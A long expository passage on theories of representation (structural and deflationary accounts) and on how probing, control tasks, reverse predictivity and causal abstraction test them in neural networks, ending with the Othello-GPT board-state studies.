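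A researcher who reports that distance in a certain layer matches distance on the ground has identified both relations, so her claim isn't empty. But she may have had a great deal of choice, because a large network offers many layers, directions and measures of similarity to try. (Causal tests face the same problem if researchers can choose the mapping freely.) Landau and Keren (2026) describe an example in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Several researchers found that larger networks increasingly agree about which inputs are similar, and suggested that the networks were converging on the structure of reality. Gröger and colleagues then proved that the number of chance correlations also grows with the size of the network. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

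### Shea's exploited correspondence

Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the towns and rivers of India before anyone surveyed the country. The Survey of India was still an achievement, because it produced maps in which a relation that people readily notice, distance on the page, matched one that mattered to the colonial government, distance on the ground.

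This suggests restricting both ends of the match. Shea's *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) argues that a match can help to determine content only if the system uses it, which means that it has to be usable. He calls a correspondence exploitable if it meets two conditions:

- The system's processing is systematically sensitive to R, so that R makes the same kind of difference whichever vehicles it holds between.
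- S, and the things it relates, matter to a task that the system performs.

The system exploits the correspondence if the match also helps to explain how it succeeds at the task. Shea holds that exploiting a correspondence is enough for content. When R holds between two vehicles, the system represents that S holds between the corresponding things. The system can therefore be wrong. If the tiny network exploited the match between its vectors and the three towns, and v₃ then moved to (4, 1), the network would misrepresent Corley as near Ashby.

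The conditions exclude many matches that are easy to find. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and one can define a relation among the calls that matches how high off the ground these predators usually are. But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds without comparing it to the other calls, so the match plays no part in its escape.

Shea also needs a way to define a system's task without relying on an observer. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that Shea does this by appealing to the past. An outcome counts as success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish or maintain the behaviour, through natural selection, learning from feedback, or the system's own survival. Frogs snap at small dark moving things because in the past those things were mostly flies,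 or at least food, so a frog that swallows an experimenter's pellet has failed, whatever the experimenter is interested in. Egan, by contrast, thinks that whether the frog has made a mistake depends partly on the scientist's purposes. Shea's answer does seem to rule out "small dark moving thing" as what the frog represents, but it is less clear that the frog's history supports "fly" over "food".

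### Ramsey's demand

A theory might specify what a state is about without showing that the state works as a representation. In 2007 the philosopher William Ramsey challenged cognitive scientists to show both. According to Facchin's *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, this means that whatever a theory calls a representation must have content and must function as a representation within the system. One can meet the second requirement by showing that the state does the same job as something everyone already counts as a representation, such as a map. Calling the state a representation explains nothing if it instead does the job of something that isn't one, such as a battery.

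Detectors are the standard example of failure. When the firing pin of a gun touches the bullet, it is more likely that someone has pulled the trigger:

P(trigger pulled | pin touches bullet) > P(trigger pulled)

A gun's firing pin moves when the trigger is pulled, and gunsmiths fit it for that reason. One could therefore say that the pin has the function of indicating the trigger's position, but we can explain how the gun works without the idea of representation. The pin just passes a cause along, as does the metal strip in a thermostat that bends as the room warms. Ramsey thinks the same is true of many supposed representations in the brain, such as a cell that fires when a certain shape appears. Structural representations looked like better candidates for real representations because a system could use them as a person uses a map.

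### The rat's map

The usual example of such a system is a set of cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported that some of a rat's hippocampal cells, now called place cells, fire mainly when the animal is in a particular place. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, notes that neighbouring place cells do not necessarily respond to neighbouring places, so the cells do not form a map that one could see by looking at the brain.

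The cells are map-like in their activity, because cells that respond to nearby places tend to activate one another. In the definition's terms, f takes each cell to the place it responds to, R is the tendency of two cells to activate each other, and S is closeness in space.

The relations among a rat's place cells matter when it plans a route. While it walks around, it could use the cells as separate detectors, for example by learning to press a lever whenever a certain cell fires. But before it sets off, the cells often fire in the order in which it is about to pass through the corresponding places. Shea supposes, as a simplification, that the rat runs through several such sequences and takes the route with the shortest one. If so, the relation among the cells (R) affects what the rat does, the relation among the places (S) matters for reaching food, and the match between R and S explains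 why the rat arrives by an efficient route. The system also passes Ramsey's test by analogy, since the rat uses its place cells as a person uses a map before a journey.

According to Artiga, there is some evidence that a system exploits a correspondence if strengthening the correspondence makes success more likely and weakening it makes success less likely. Suppose an experimenter could make a rat's place cells for two distant corners activate each other strongly. On Shea's account, the rat should start choosing bad routes, even though every cell still responds to the right place.

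In the primary visual cortex, by contrast, the map is visible in the layout of the cells, because neighboring cells respond to nearby parts of the visual field. One explanation is that these cells need strong connections with one another, and short connections use less energy. Artiga argues that if this is the only reason for the layout, moving the cells would not affect vision as long as each kept its connections. A researcher can therefore find a map in a brain that makes no use of it, and the same could happen in a neural network.

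### Two questions for a language model

Williams divides the question of whether a language model exploits a correspondence into two. The causal sensitivity question is whether the internal relation affects the model's later processing. The success relevance question is whether the model's success depends on how well that relation matches the one outside the model.

An example from Shea shows why sensitivity is needed. In it, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to match some relation among things around the person. The shades represent nothing, because no process in the brain takes differences in colour as input.

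Meng and colleagues (2022) changed particular activations in a language model and traced the effects through later layers. Williams points out that this shows sensitivity to the activations, but not to the relations between them, which this requirement demands. In the example of the towns, changing v₁ might change the network's answer about Ashby even if the distance from v₁ to v₃ had no effect.

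Mallory gives a reason to expect that transformers can be sensitive to some relations. A transformer determines how much information to move from one position in the text to another by computing a dot product between vectors derived from the two positions, and the result depends on how the vectors are related. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, an older design that compresses the text so far into a single vector and has no operation for comparing the vectors of different words.

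But a researcher can find a relation between vectors that the transformer doesn't compute. Researchers often collect vectors by giving a model one town at a time, and then make the comparisons themselves. The vectors for Ashby and Corley may never occur in the same run. Shea discusses a similar case in honeybees, whose dances show other bees where nectar is. Similar dances indicate similar directions, so relations between dances correspond to relations between directions. But a bee follows one dance at a time without comparing it with others, so Shea concludes that bees don't exploit this correspondence.

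Sensitivity alone is not enough either. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may be highly sensitive to those internal distances, but the match doesn't explain the frog's success at catching flies, because the asteroids have nothing to do with it. For a language model trained only on text, Williams's main concern is that its success might be explained by a match with patterns in how people use words, rather than with the world those words describe.

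Some cognitive scientists include both requirements in their definition of a world model. Williams quotes Yildirim and Paul (2024), who define world models as "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of real things, the relations among them and the processes they take part in. By "behaviorally efficacious" they mean that the structure should support accurate planning and rewarding actions. An accurate map that a network never used would not meet this definition, and neither would reliable habits without a matching structure. Because the definition includes processes, it also seems to require more than a record of where things are.

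### Do structural representations do the job?

Several critics think Ramsey's demand defeats structural representations too, because simple detectors are structural representations. Artiga's example is a cricket that listens for bats. Suppose a cell in its ear is on when there is ultrasound and off when there isn't. The cell fires 50 times faster when on, and ultrasound has, say, 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. "Fires 50 times faster than" thus corresponds to "has 20,000 times the frequency of", and the cricket escapes because the cell's states correspond to the sounds.

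Artiga replies that this shows only that the cricket uses the two states. If the cricket were injected with a substance that made the cell fire 100 times faster when it is on, it would escape as often as before, as long as the cell still turned on for bats and off otherwise. So the relation between the states doesn't contribute to the escape. He thinks that critics and defenders have been arguing about different things, because "exploiting a structure" can mean at least five things. In the table below, each reading adds a condition to the one above it.

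| Condition added | Example that meets it |
|---|---|
| The system uses vehicles whose correspondence with outside things helps explain its success | The cricket's bat detector |
| It also uses the relation among the vehicles | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
| Some component responds to that relation | Neurons that fire in step when they respond to features of one object |
| The system performs several mathematical operations on the vehicles | An insect that finds food by comparing its view with a remembered one |
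| It can do so when its surroundings are not driving the activity | Place cells |

The stricter readings exclude the cricket, but Artiga thinks they bring two new problems. First, the added conditions, rather than the structural match, may be what makes a system representational. The ability to deal with absent things is already a mark of representation, so we would credit a planning rat with representations even without a theory about structure. Artiga accepts that the match helps explain the rat's success, but doubts that it explains why the rat's cells count as representing. Second, the conditions don't seem to belong together. A body clock, for example, is a detector of the time of day, yet it can run for days without light. A definition that combines such separable features may not pick out a single natural kind.

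Distinguishing readings works less well against Facchin, because he targets the most demanding account he knows, that of the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski. He argues that some detectors meet even that account's conditions, and concludes that structural representations are causal intermediaries like the firing pin. His later *Neural Representations Unobserved* argues that neuroscientists have not observed structural representations in the brain at any scale.

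Poldrack, a neuroscientist, thinks that representations in brains and artificial networks meet Ramsey's demand. He argues that any system that behaves adaptively must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world, because there are too many possible inputs to memorise. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so there are 256^1,542,984 possible pictures of that size. His argument gives a strong reason to expect some internal organisation that suits the world, but it does not show that the system uses this organisation as a map. A critic could say that evolution or training had just produced a very good set of detectors.

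Mamak and Miłkowski meet the demand more directly. On their account, a representational mechanism has to evaluate its information, for instance by comparing several sources and detecting when they disagree. Some theories describe the brain as doing this when it predicts what its senses will register and revises its model if the prediction fails. A firing pin cannot detect that it is in the wrong position. This requirement gives representations a job that simple detectors don't do, but it also invites Artiga's objection. If checking for errors is what makes a mechanism representational, the structural match may be only what the mechanism checks.

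### What structuralists and deflationists still disagree about

Both sides of this dispute can give a role to structure and to success. Shea holds that a match contributes to content only if the system uses it. Egan requires vehicles with causal roles, and her theory proper could include everything in the account of the rat's planning: how the cells activate one another, how the rat selects a sequence, and the fact that the cells' relations match the layout of the arena. Suárez also allows that a match may be what supports inferences in a particular case. The two sides still disagree about whether the match itself explains the system's success and whether it determines what the vehicles represent.

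The structuralist has a good case that the match explains behaviour when a system copes with new combinations. Artiga notes that one can fully explain a simple light detector by listing the cause and effect of each of its states. A similar list for the rat would need an entry for every journey, which for 50 places means 2,450 pairs of start and goal. The list would give no reason to expect the right route between a pair that the rat had never tried. The match gives such a reason, and it also predicts which routes will go wrong if someone alters the connections between cells. A deflationist can accept this explanation without treating the match as representational content.

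The structuralist's harder task is to determine content. In an open arena, a rat can travel quickly between places that are close together. The relations among its place cells match both closeness and travel time, and both help to explain how it reaches food efficiently. If an experimenter puts up a wall, some places that are close together take longer to travel between. The rat's next choice of route may then show which relation its cells now follow, but not which one they represented before the wall went up. Shea would look for the relation that explains the rat's past success, but if the rat learned only in the open, both relations explain it. He would then have to accept that the content is partly indeterminate or find another fact that determines it, while Egan would let the scientist choose the description that suits her question.

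## How the two standards are turned into tests on neural networks

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network and set any of them to an exact value, so they can test some claims about representation that philosophers could only argue about. But they first have to decide which measurement bears on which claim.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four things that philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists look for in a representation:

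- The state carries information, meaning that it varies with something else, usually in the world.
- The information is useful for the system's goals.
- The information is in a usable format, one that later stages of processing could plausibly read.
- The system actually uses the state, so that changing it changes what happens next.

A state can have some of these without the others. The signals leaving the eye contain enough information to tell a cat from a dog, but a simple decoder couldn't extract that information until the brain had processed the signals much further. The texture of a maze's walls may be easy to decode from a rat's brain cells, even though texture doesn't help the rat find the food.

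Baker and colleagues then sort research into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information is a representation, which is roughly how machine-learning researchers use the word. Level 1 doesn't allow for error. For example, someone wearing prism glasses that flip her view will reach to the wrong side, even though her visual system carries as much information as before. Level 2 also requires the information to be useful or in a usable format, which researchers typically check with a simple probe. Level 3 requires that the system actually use the information, which researchers usually establish by intervening.

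Baker and colleagues insist that no level is better than the others, since each suits different research. But when they informally polled researchers at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some said they thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, and none reported the reverse. A reader who also thinks at the higher level could easily mistake a Level 2 result for a Level 3 one.

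### Harding's three criteria

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns three widely accepted conditions on representation into measurements. The method divides a network at a chosen layer. The earlier layers turn each input into a vector of activations, and the later layers turn that vector into an output. The activations represent a property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could misrepresent it.

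A probe measures the information. The information that the activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's average error, measured in bits, can't be smaller than the remaining uncertainty. A probe with an error of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

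To test for use, a researcher removes the information and sees whether the output gets worse. But nobody knows how the later layers extract the property, if they do, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for those layers. If the property is grammatical number, the intervention should make every plausible and successful probe for number less certain, while leaving probes for other properties almost unchanged. The output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "The man with the children". If it uses information about number, removing that information should bring the two close to 50% each. If the model switched to "was" instead, its output might be worse, but this would not show that it had used number.

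The test for misrepresentation is the opposite experiment and starts with a mistake by the model. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it of treating "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then accepts the sentence, its original activations misrepresented the word as a verb.

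Activation patching can't always replace this experiment, because it copies activations from a run on another sentence, and the model may have misrepresented the property in that run too. Harding also concedes that researchers can't control for every other property. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention changes one without the other, it may be indeterminate which the activations represent, as Egan would expect.

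Harding lets the researcher choose the task by which an output is judged better or worse, whereas Shea thinks the system's history should determine that task. A structuralist who uses Harding's tests must therefore also argue that training shaped the network to do the chosen task.

### Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model

Harding's examples are properties of sentences. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a “World Model”?*, extend the approach to whatever produced the data. Their main worked example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Radford's team found that one of its neurons predicted whether a review was positive or negative as well as the best systems of the time.

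| Symbol | General meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world | Reviewers and their feelings |
| α: W → X | How the world produces the input | People write reviews, and researchers collect them |
| X | The input | The text of a review |
| f₁: X → Z | The network up to the chosen point | Its calculations up to the neurons |
| Z | Activations | The values of all the neurons |
| f₂: Z → Y | The rest of the network | Its final calculations |
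| Y | The output | The next character |
| M | The world model | The writer's sentiment |
| g: Z → M | A simple function that reads M from the activations | Looking at one neuron |
| φ₁: W → M | A simple function from the world to M | A person's judgement of the sentiment |

The activations contain a world model if, for every state w of the world,

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w)

The equation requires that two routes from a reviewer to a sentiment give the same answer. One route goes through the review, the network and the neuron, and the other is a person's judgement. In practice, Li and colleagues accept a good approximation.

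Both g and φ₁ must come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance. Without this restriction, a researcher could compute almost anything from the activations and call the result a world model. Even with it, some uninteresting cases remain, so Li and colleagues define three further conditions:

- The model is learned if no equally simple function reads M directly from the input.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function reads M from the output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative must hold that information somewhere, so finding it there would be no surprise.
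- It is causal if M determines some aspect A of the output. Formally, there are functions h: Y → A and φ₂: M → A such that h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)) for any activations z.

Radford and colleagues tested causation by fixing the neuron at one of two values while the network generated text. People judged the text to be negative at one value and positive at the other. The aspect A is therefore the sentiment of the generated text. The model isn't causally complete, since sentiment alone doesn't determine the next character. Li and colleagues mention a later paper that questioned the neuron's role in prediction, but they find its results unclear.

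The neuron probably counts as emergent, because a single next character reveals little about sentiment. Whether it counts as learned depends on what we call simple. Looking at one neuron is comparable to looking at one character of the review, which would reveal almost nothing about sentiment. But counting words such as "great" and "awful" is also fairly simple, and it would often give the correct sentiment.

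Inputs can contain more structure than one might expect. Counts of how often words occur near each other already form a rough linear model of relations such as the one between a country and its capital. A theorem by Floris Takens gives a more surprising case. Suppose someone repeatedly measures one quantity that depends on the state of a system with n changing variables. Under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive measurements are enough to reconstruct the state of the whole system, up to a smooth distortion. A network trained on those measurements could seem to have discovered the system's hidden state even though a short stretch of its input already contained it.

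This definition is closer to a structural account than a deflationary one, because it requires a match between the world and something inside the network. It doesn't settle whether the network exploits the match. More positive reviews may produce higher activations, but an experiment that fixes the neuron at two values doesn't show that the network predicts better because of this ordering. Li and colleagues deliberately leave success out of the definition. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and they don't think it would have a model of the game. They also leave out the ability to simulate the effects of actions, so their definition covers maps but not the simulators on Andreas's scale.

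### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random and trained new probes on these meaningless labels. A probe can learn the random tags only by memorising which word has which tag. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

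selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network gained a tenth of a point on the real task but was also far better at memorising. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to tell apart.

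Control tasks rely on the assumption that the activations contain nothing that helps with the random labels, so any success comes from the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this assumption and describes a probe that looked the least selective on a control task but the most selective on another test. Researchers still use control tasks, and now often design them to test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 of its main probes did better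 with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that even a network with random weights can allow an accurate linear probe if it is wide enough. Each random unit responds to the input differently, and a weighted sum of enough of these responses can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. The property can therefore be easy to read with a simple probe even though the network has learned nothing.

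They suggest also running the prediction backwards. An ordinary probe predicts the property from the activations, whereas reverse predictivity measures how well the property predicts the activations. Write a(x) for the activations on input x, ā for their average, and p(x) for the properties of interest. After finding the matrix B and vector c that give the best linear prediction, one computes

R²_rev = 1 − E‖a(x) − Bp(x) − c‖² / E‖a(x) − ā‖²

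where E stands for the average over inputs. The fraction is the share of the variation in the activations that the properties leave unexplained. If the activations have a total variance of 10 and the positions of objects account for 2 of it, R²_rev is 0.2.

The three researchers first tried this in a simulation. They took pairs of coordinates, scrambled them through a fixed set of random waves, and passed the result to a small network. Some of the networks had random weights, and others learned to report the coordinates. With 1,024 units, the results were:

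| Network | Coordinates predicted from activations (R²) | Activations predicted from coordinates (R²_rev) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | About 1 | About 0.2 |
| Trained | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |

An ordinary probe could not distinguish the three networks. Almost all the variation in the last network's activations came from the coordinates, while most of the variation in the untrained network's activations had no linear relation to them.

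They then tested DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels, on drawn scenes in which they knew the position of every person and animal. A linear probe recovered the positions with an average R² of 0.88. An untrained copy scored 0.33, or 0.66 with a better-tuned probe. The gap in reverse predictivity was proportionally wider, at 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained copy. The 0.18 is better than it looks, because a dozen position coordinates can explain only a limited share of the variation in a layer with 768 activations. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained model reached 35% of the highest possible value and the untrained copy reached 5%.

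Probes trained on one drawing style also worked to some extent on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. Some other results favoured training less clearly. Larger versions of DINOv3 located objects better, but position accounted for a smaller share of their variation. On two standard collections of simple images, probes worked better on trained models than on untrained ones, but the trained models had lower reverse predictivity.

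Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that an accurate probe doesn't show that a network organises its activations around the property. The network could still represent the property, because a general-purpose network has to track thousands of properties, and one of them could account for a tiny share of the variation in activations and still control the output. A low reverse predictivity score also can't rule out a curved arrangement that a linear method misses. Neither Shea nor Egan requires a property to dominate a layer, so reverse predictivity is more useful for checking claims about organisation than for testing representation. The experiments covered only vision models, but the same measurements would work on language models.

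### Interventions and causal abstraction

An intervention that changes the output shows that some activations matter. Causal abstraction is a stricter method that compares the network with an explicit algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task in which a network receives four items and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does:

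(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

The method works as follows:

1. Write down a candidate algorithm. One candidate checks whether x₁ equals x₂ and stores the result as v₁, does the same for x₃ and x₄ to get v₂, and answers "yes" if v₁ and v₂ agree.
2. Choose an alignment, which assigns one part of the network's activations to v₁ and another part to v₂.
3. Take a base input, such as (A, A, B, C). Here v₁ is true and v₂ is false, so the correct answer is "no".
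4. Take a source input, such as (D, E, F, F). Here v₁ is false and v₂ is true, so the correct answer is again "no".
5. Run the algorithm on the base input, but with v₁ from the source input. Both values are now false, so it answers "yes".
6. Run the network on the base input, but replace the activations assigned to v₁ with those from the source run. Check whether it also answers "yes".

Without the swap, the network answers "no" to both inputs. If it answers "yes" after the swap, the simplest explanation is that the swapped activations carried the result of the first comparison. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm agree.

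*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network holds each variable. A stricter definition therefore requires the alignment to divide the activations into separate blocks, one for each variable, though some activations may be left over. Blocks of individual neurons often fail because networks spread information across many units. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map, a reversible transformation of the activations, make the swap in the new coordinates and then transform the activations back. They usually restrict the map to rotations or similar linear transformations, and train it to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible.

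The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it if the map can be arbitrarily complex. The most important assumption is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. They also assume that some setting of each layer's activations would produce each possible output, that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

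The result holds because, if every input produces distinct activations, a complex enough map can in effect identify the input, compute the value of v₁ itself, and find activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map can then perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that people can find such maps in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their candidate algorithm checks the order in which the two names appear. With a complex map, models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, although they couldn't do the task. With a linear map, the match came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model got better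 at the task.

The complex map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data. Researchers can therefore guard against trivial matches by keeping the map simple and testing it on new material. But networks seem to hold some information in non-linear ways, and a linear map would miss it. Sutter and colleagues say that they lean towards linear maps because of their results, but that they can't formally justify the preference.

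Linear maps do not remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a language model with an extra neuron that has no effect on the output. Suppose this neuron registers the gender of a sentence's subject, while a separate direction in the activations controls whether the verb is plural. A researcher could choose a direction at 45° to both. If the source and base sentences differ by one unit on the gender neuron and not at all in number, swapping the source's activations into the base along this direction moves the base's activations half a unit along both the gender neuron and the number direction. The verb may change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model uses gender to choose it.

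*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this problem to arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough standard, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Many people assumed that requiring the right causes and effects would block such arguments. Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that this requirement isn't enough if the mapping is unrestricted, much as Newman showed that a match in structure is trivial if one can choose any relation.

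The theorem is a problem for both philosophical camps. Structuralists need a mapping from vehicles to the world, and Egan needs one from physical states to vehicles before she can say what a network computes. Her realism about vehicles means little if one can choose that mapping freely. Harding's idea of treating probes as stand-ins for the later layers suggests that a mapping should extract only what those layers could plausibly extract themselves, a restriction either camp could accept.

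### Seven tests for the cases

Showing that an intervention changes a network's output doesn't show how the network succeeds. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, counts a state as a representation if it carries information that the system can exploit, plays a causal role, and enables robust behaviour, which small changes in conditions don't disturb. Yetman leaves open whether every representation must meet these conditions, but argues against requiring success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map. Shea could reply that maps exist because people usually succeed with them. The example still shows that researchers should test separately for use, success and robustness.

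One can put seven tests to any claim that a network represents something:

1. The property is readable. A simple probe recovers it from the activations, including on inputs outside the probe's training data. Structuralists and deflationists both usually start here. For Suárez, a reading from which a researcher can draw inferences may already represent the property for that researcher.
2. It is absent from the raw input and from controls. The same kind of probe does clearly worse on the input itself, on an untrained network and on random labels. Neither philosophical standard strictly requires this, because a network could make good use of structure that was already in its input. Anyone who says that the network learned the structure does need it.
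3. The activations match the world in structure. Relations among them correspond to relations among the things outside, and the researcher specifies both relations before looking for the match. Only structuralists require this. Tests of whether a network's states are coherent with one another, such as those on taxi routes in Manhattan, also bear on it.
4. The network uses the activations. Changing them changes the output as the claimed content predicts, on new inputs and with a mapping too simple to do the work itself. Egan requires this of a vehicle. Shea asks for more, since the output must also depend on the relations between vehicles.
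5. Success depends on the match. The network does worse at its task when researchers weaken the correspondence and better when they restore it. This is Williams's success relevance question, and it matters mainly to structuralists. Harding's experiment on "waltzes" is a small version of it, because it corrects one error and checks whether the output improves.
6. The result survives changed conditions. A structuralist expects the network to keep succeeding wherever the match still holds, and a deflationist expects a good description to keep giving correct predictions. One way to check is the inductive bias probe, which researchers have applied to networks trained on planetary orbits.
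7. The description is useful to the investigator. People who describe the activations by their content explain, predict or change the network's behaviour better than people who have only the causal facts. For a deflationist like Egan, this justifies talk of content once the causal facts are in place. A structuralist may welcome it, but doesn't think that it makes the claim true. The use also has to be the right kind. A security system could recognise someone by her brain waves, as Baker and colleagues note, without this telling anyone what those waves represent in her brain.

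## Othello-GPT and the state of the board

A list of Othello moves shows which squares have discs on them but not the discs' colours, because every move changes the colour of some discs already on the board. A program that predicts legal moves from such a list must either work out the colours or manage without them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on these lists, looked for the state of the board in its internal activations, and then tried to change what they found.

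### The game and the network

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs fill the central squares at the start, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if the new disc traps at least one of the opponent's discs in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes.

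If letters mark the rows and numbers mark the columns, Black starts on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens with C5. This traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5, so it turns black. White can now play C4, C6 or E6, because each traps one black disc against the white disc on E4.

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers, 512 activations per layer at each position, and about 25 million weights. Its vocabulary consists of the 60 squares on which players can place discs. Nothing in its input indicates that there is a board or that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The table shows how often each copy's most probable next move was illegal in games outside its training data, and how often the best probes misclassified a square.

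| Network | Illegal moves | Linear probe errors | Non-linear probe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Memorising games can't explain the low rate of illegal moves. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves, and it still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

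### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations at one layer. Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on an untrained one, while probes that were themselves small neural networks did far better. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained networks represent the board non-linearly. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the probe, rather than the network, might have computed the board.

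The untrained network partly answers this worry, since the same kind of probe misread a quarter of its squares. The intervention answers it better:

1. Give the network a partial game and choose one square to change.
2. At the position of the last move, adjust the activations x in small steps so that the probe comes closer to reporting the altered board: x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x. Here L measures the mismatch between the probe's report and the altered board, and α sets the size of the step.
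3. Run the next layer, then make the same adjustment to its activations, and continue to the last layer. This is necessary because later layers also take in information from earlier positions in the list, which still fits the original board. In one example, the layer after the first adjustment restored the disc's old colour.
4. Count the legal moves on the altered board, take that number of the network's most probable moves, and compare the two sets. Every wrong move included and every right move left out counts as one error.

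In the game that began with C5, a researcher might turn D5 white again inside the network. White's legal moves would then be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. If the network's top five included C6 in place of B5, that would count as two errors, one for including C6 and one for omitting B5.

No real game can lead to that altered board, because playing C5 has to turn D5 black. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. The edited network made an average of 0.12 errors on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. The unedited network's predictions, checked against the same altered boards, averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors. The result on the unreachable boards is more impressive, because the network had never needed to predict a move from any of them.

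These small numbers mean that the investigator's edit succeeded, but the edited network plays the actual game badly because it recommends moves that the real board doesn't allow. The description "this pattern represents a white disc on D5" correctly predicts which illegal moves it will recommend.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they used the labels "black" and "white". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the network trained on random games but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes for these labels classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. With the black and white labels, the best linear probe had reached 75.0% accuracy and the best non-linear probe 98.7%.

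A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, and let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

c = m × t

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations. If the network has one direction for m and another for t, a linear probe can read m directly, but no weighted sum of m and t has the same sign as c in all four cases. A small neural network used as a probe can recover c because it can, in effect, multiply m and t.

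The new labels also made the intervention much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, without gradual adjustment. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 for the unedited network in both cases. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it to undo a flip reduced the average from 1.686 errors to 0.486.

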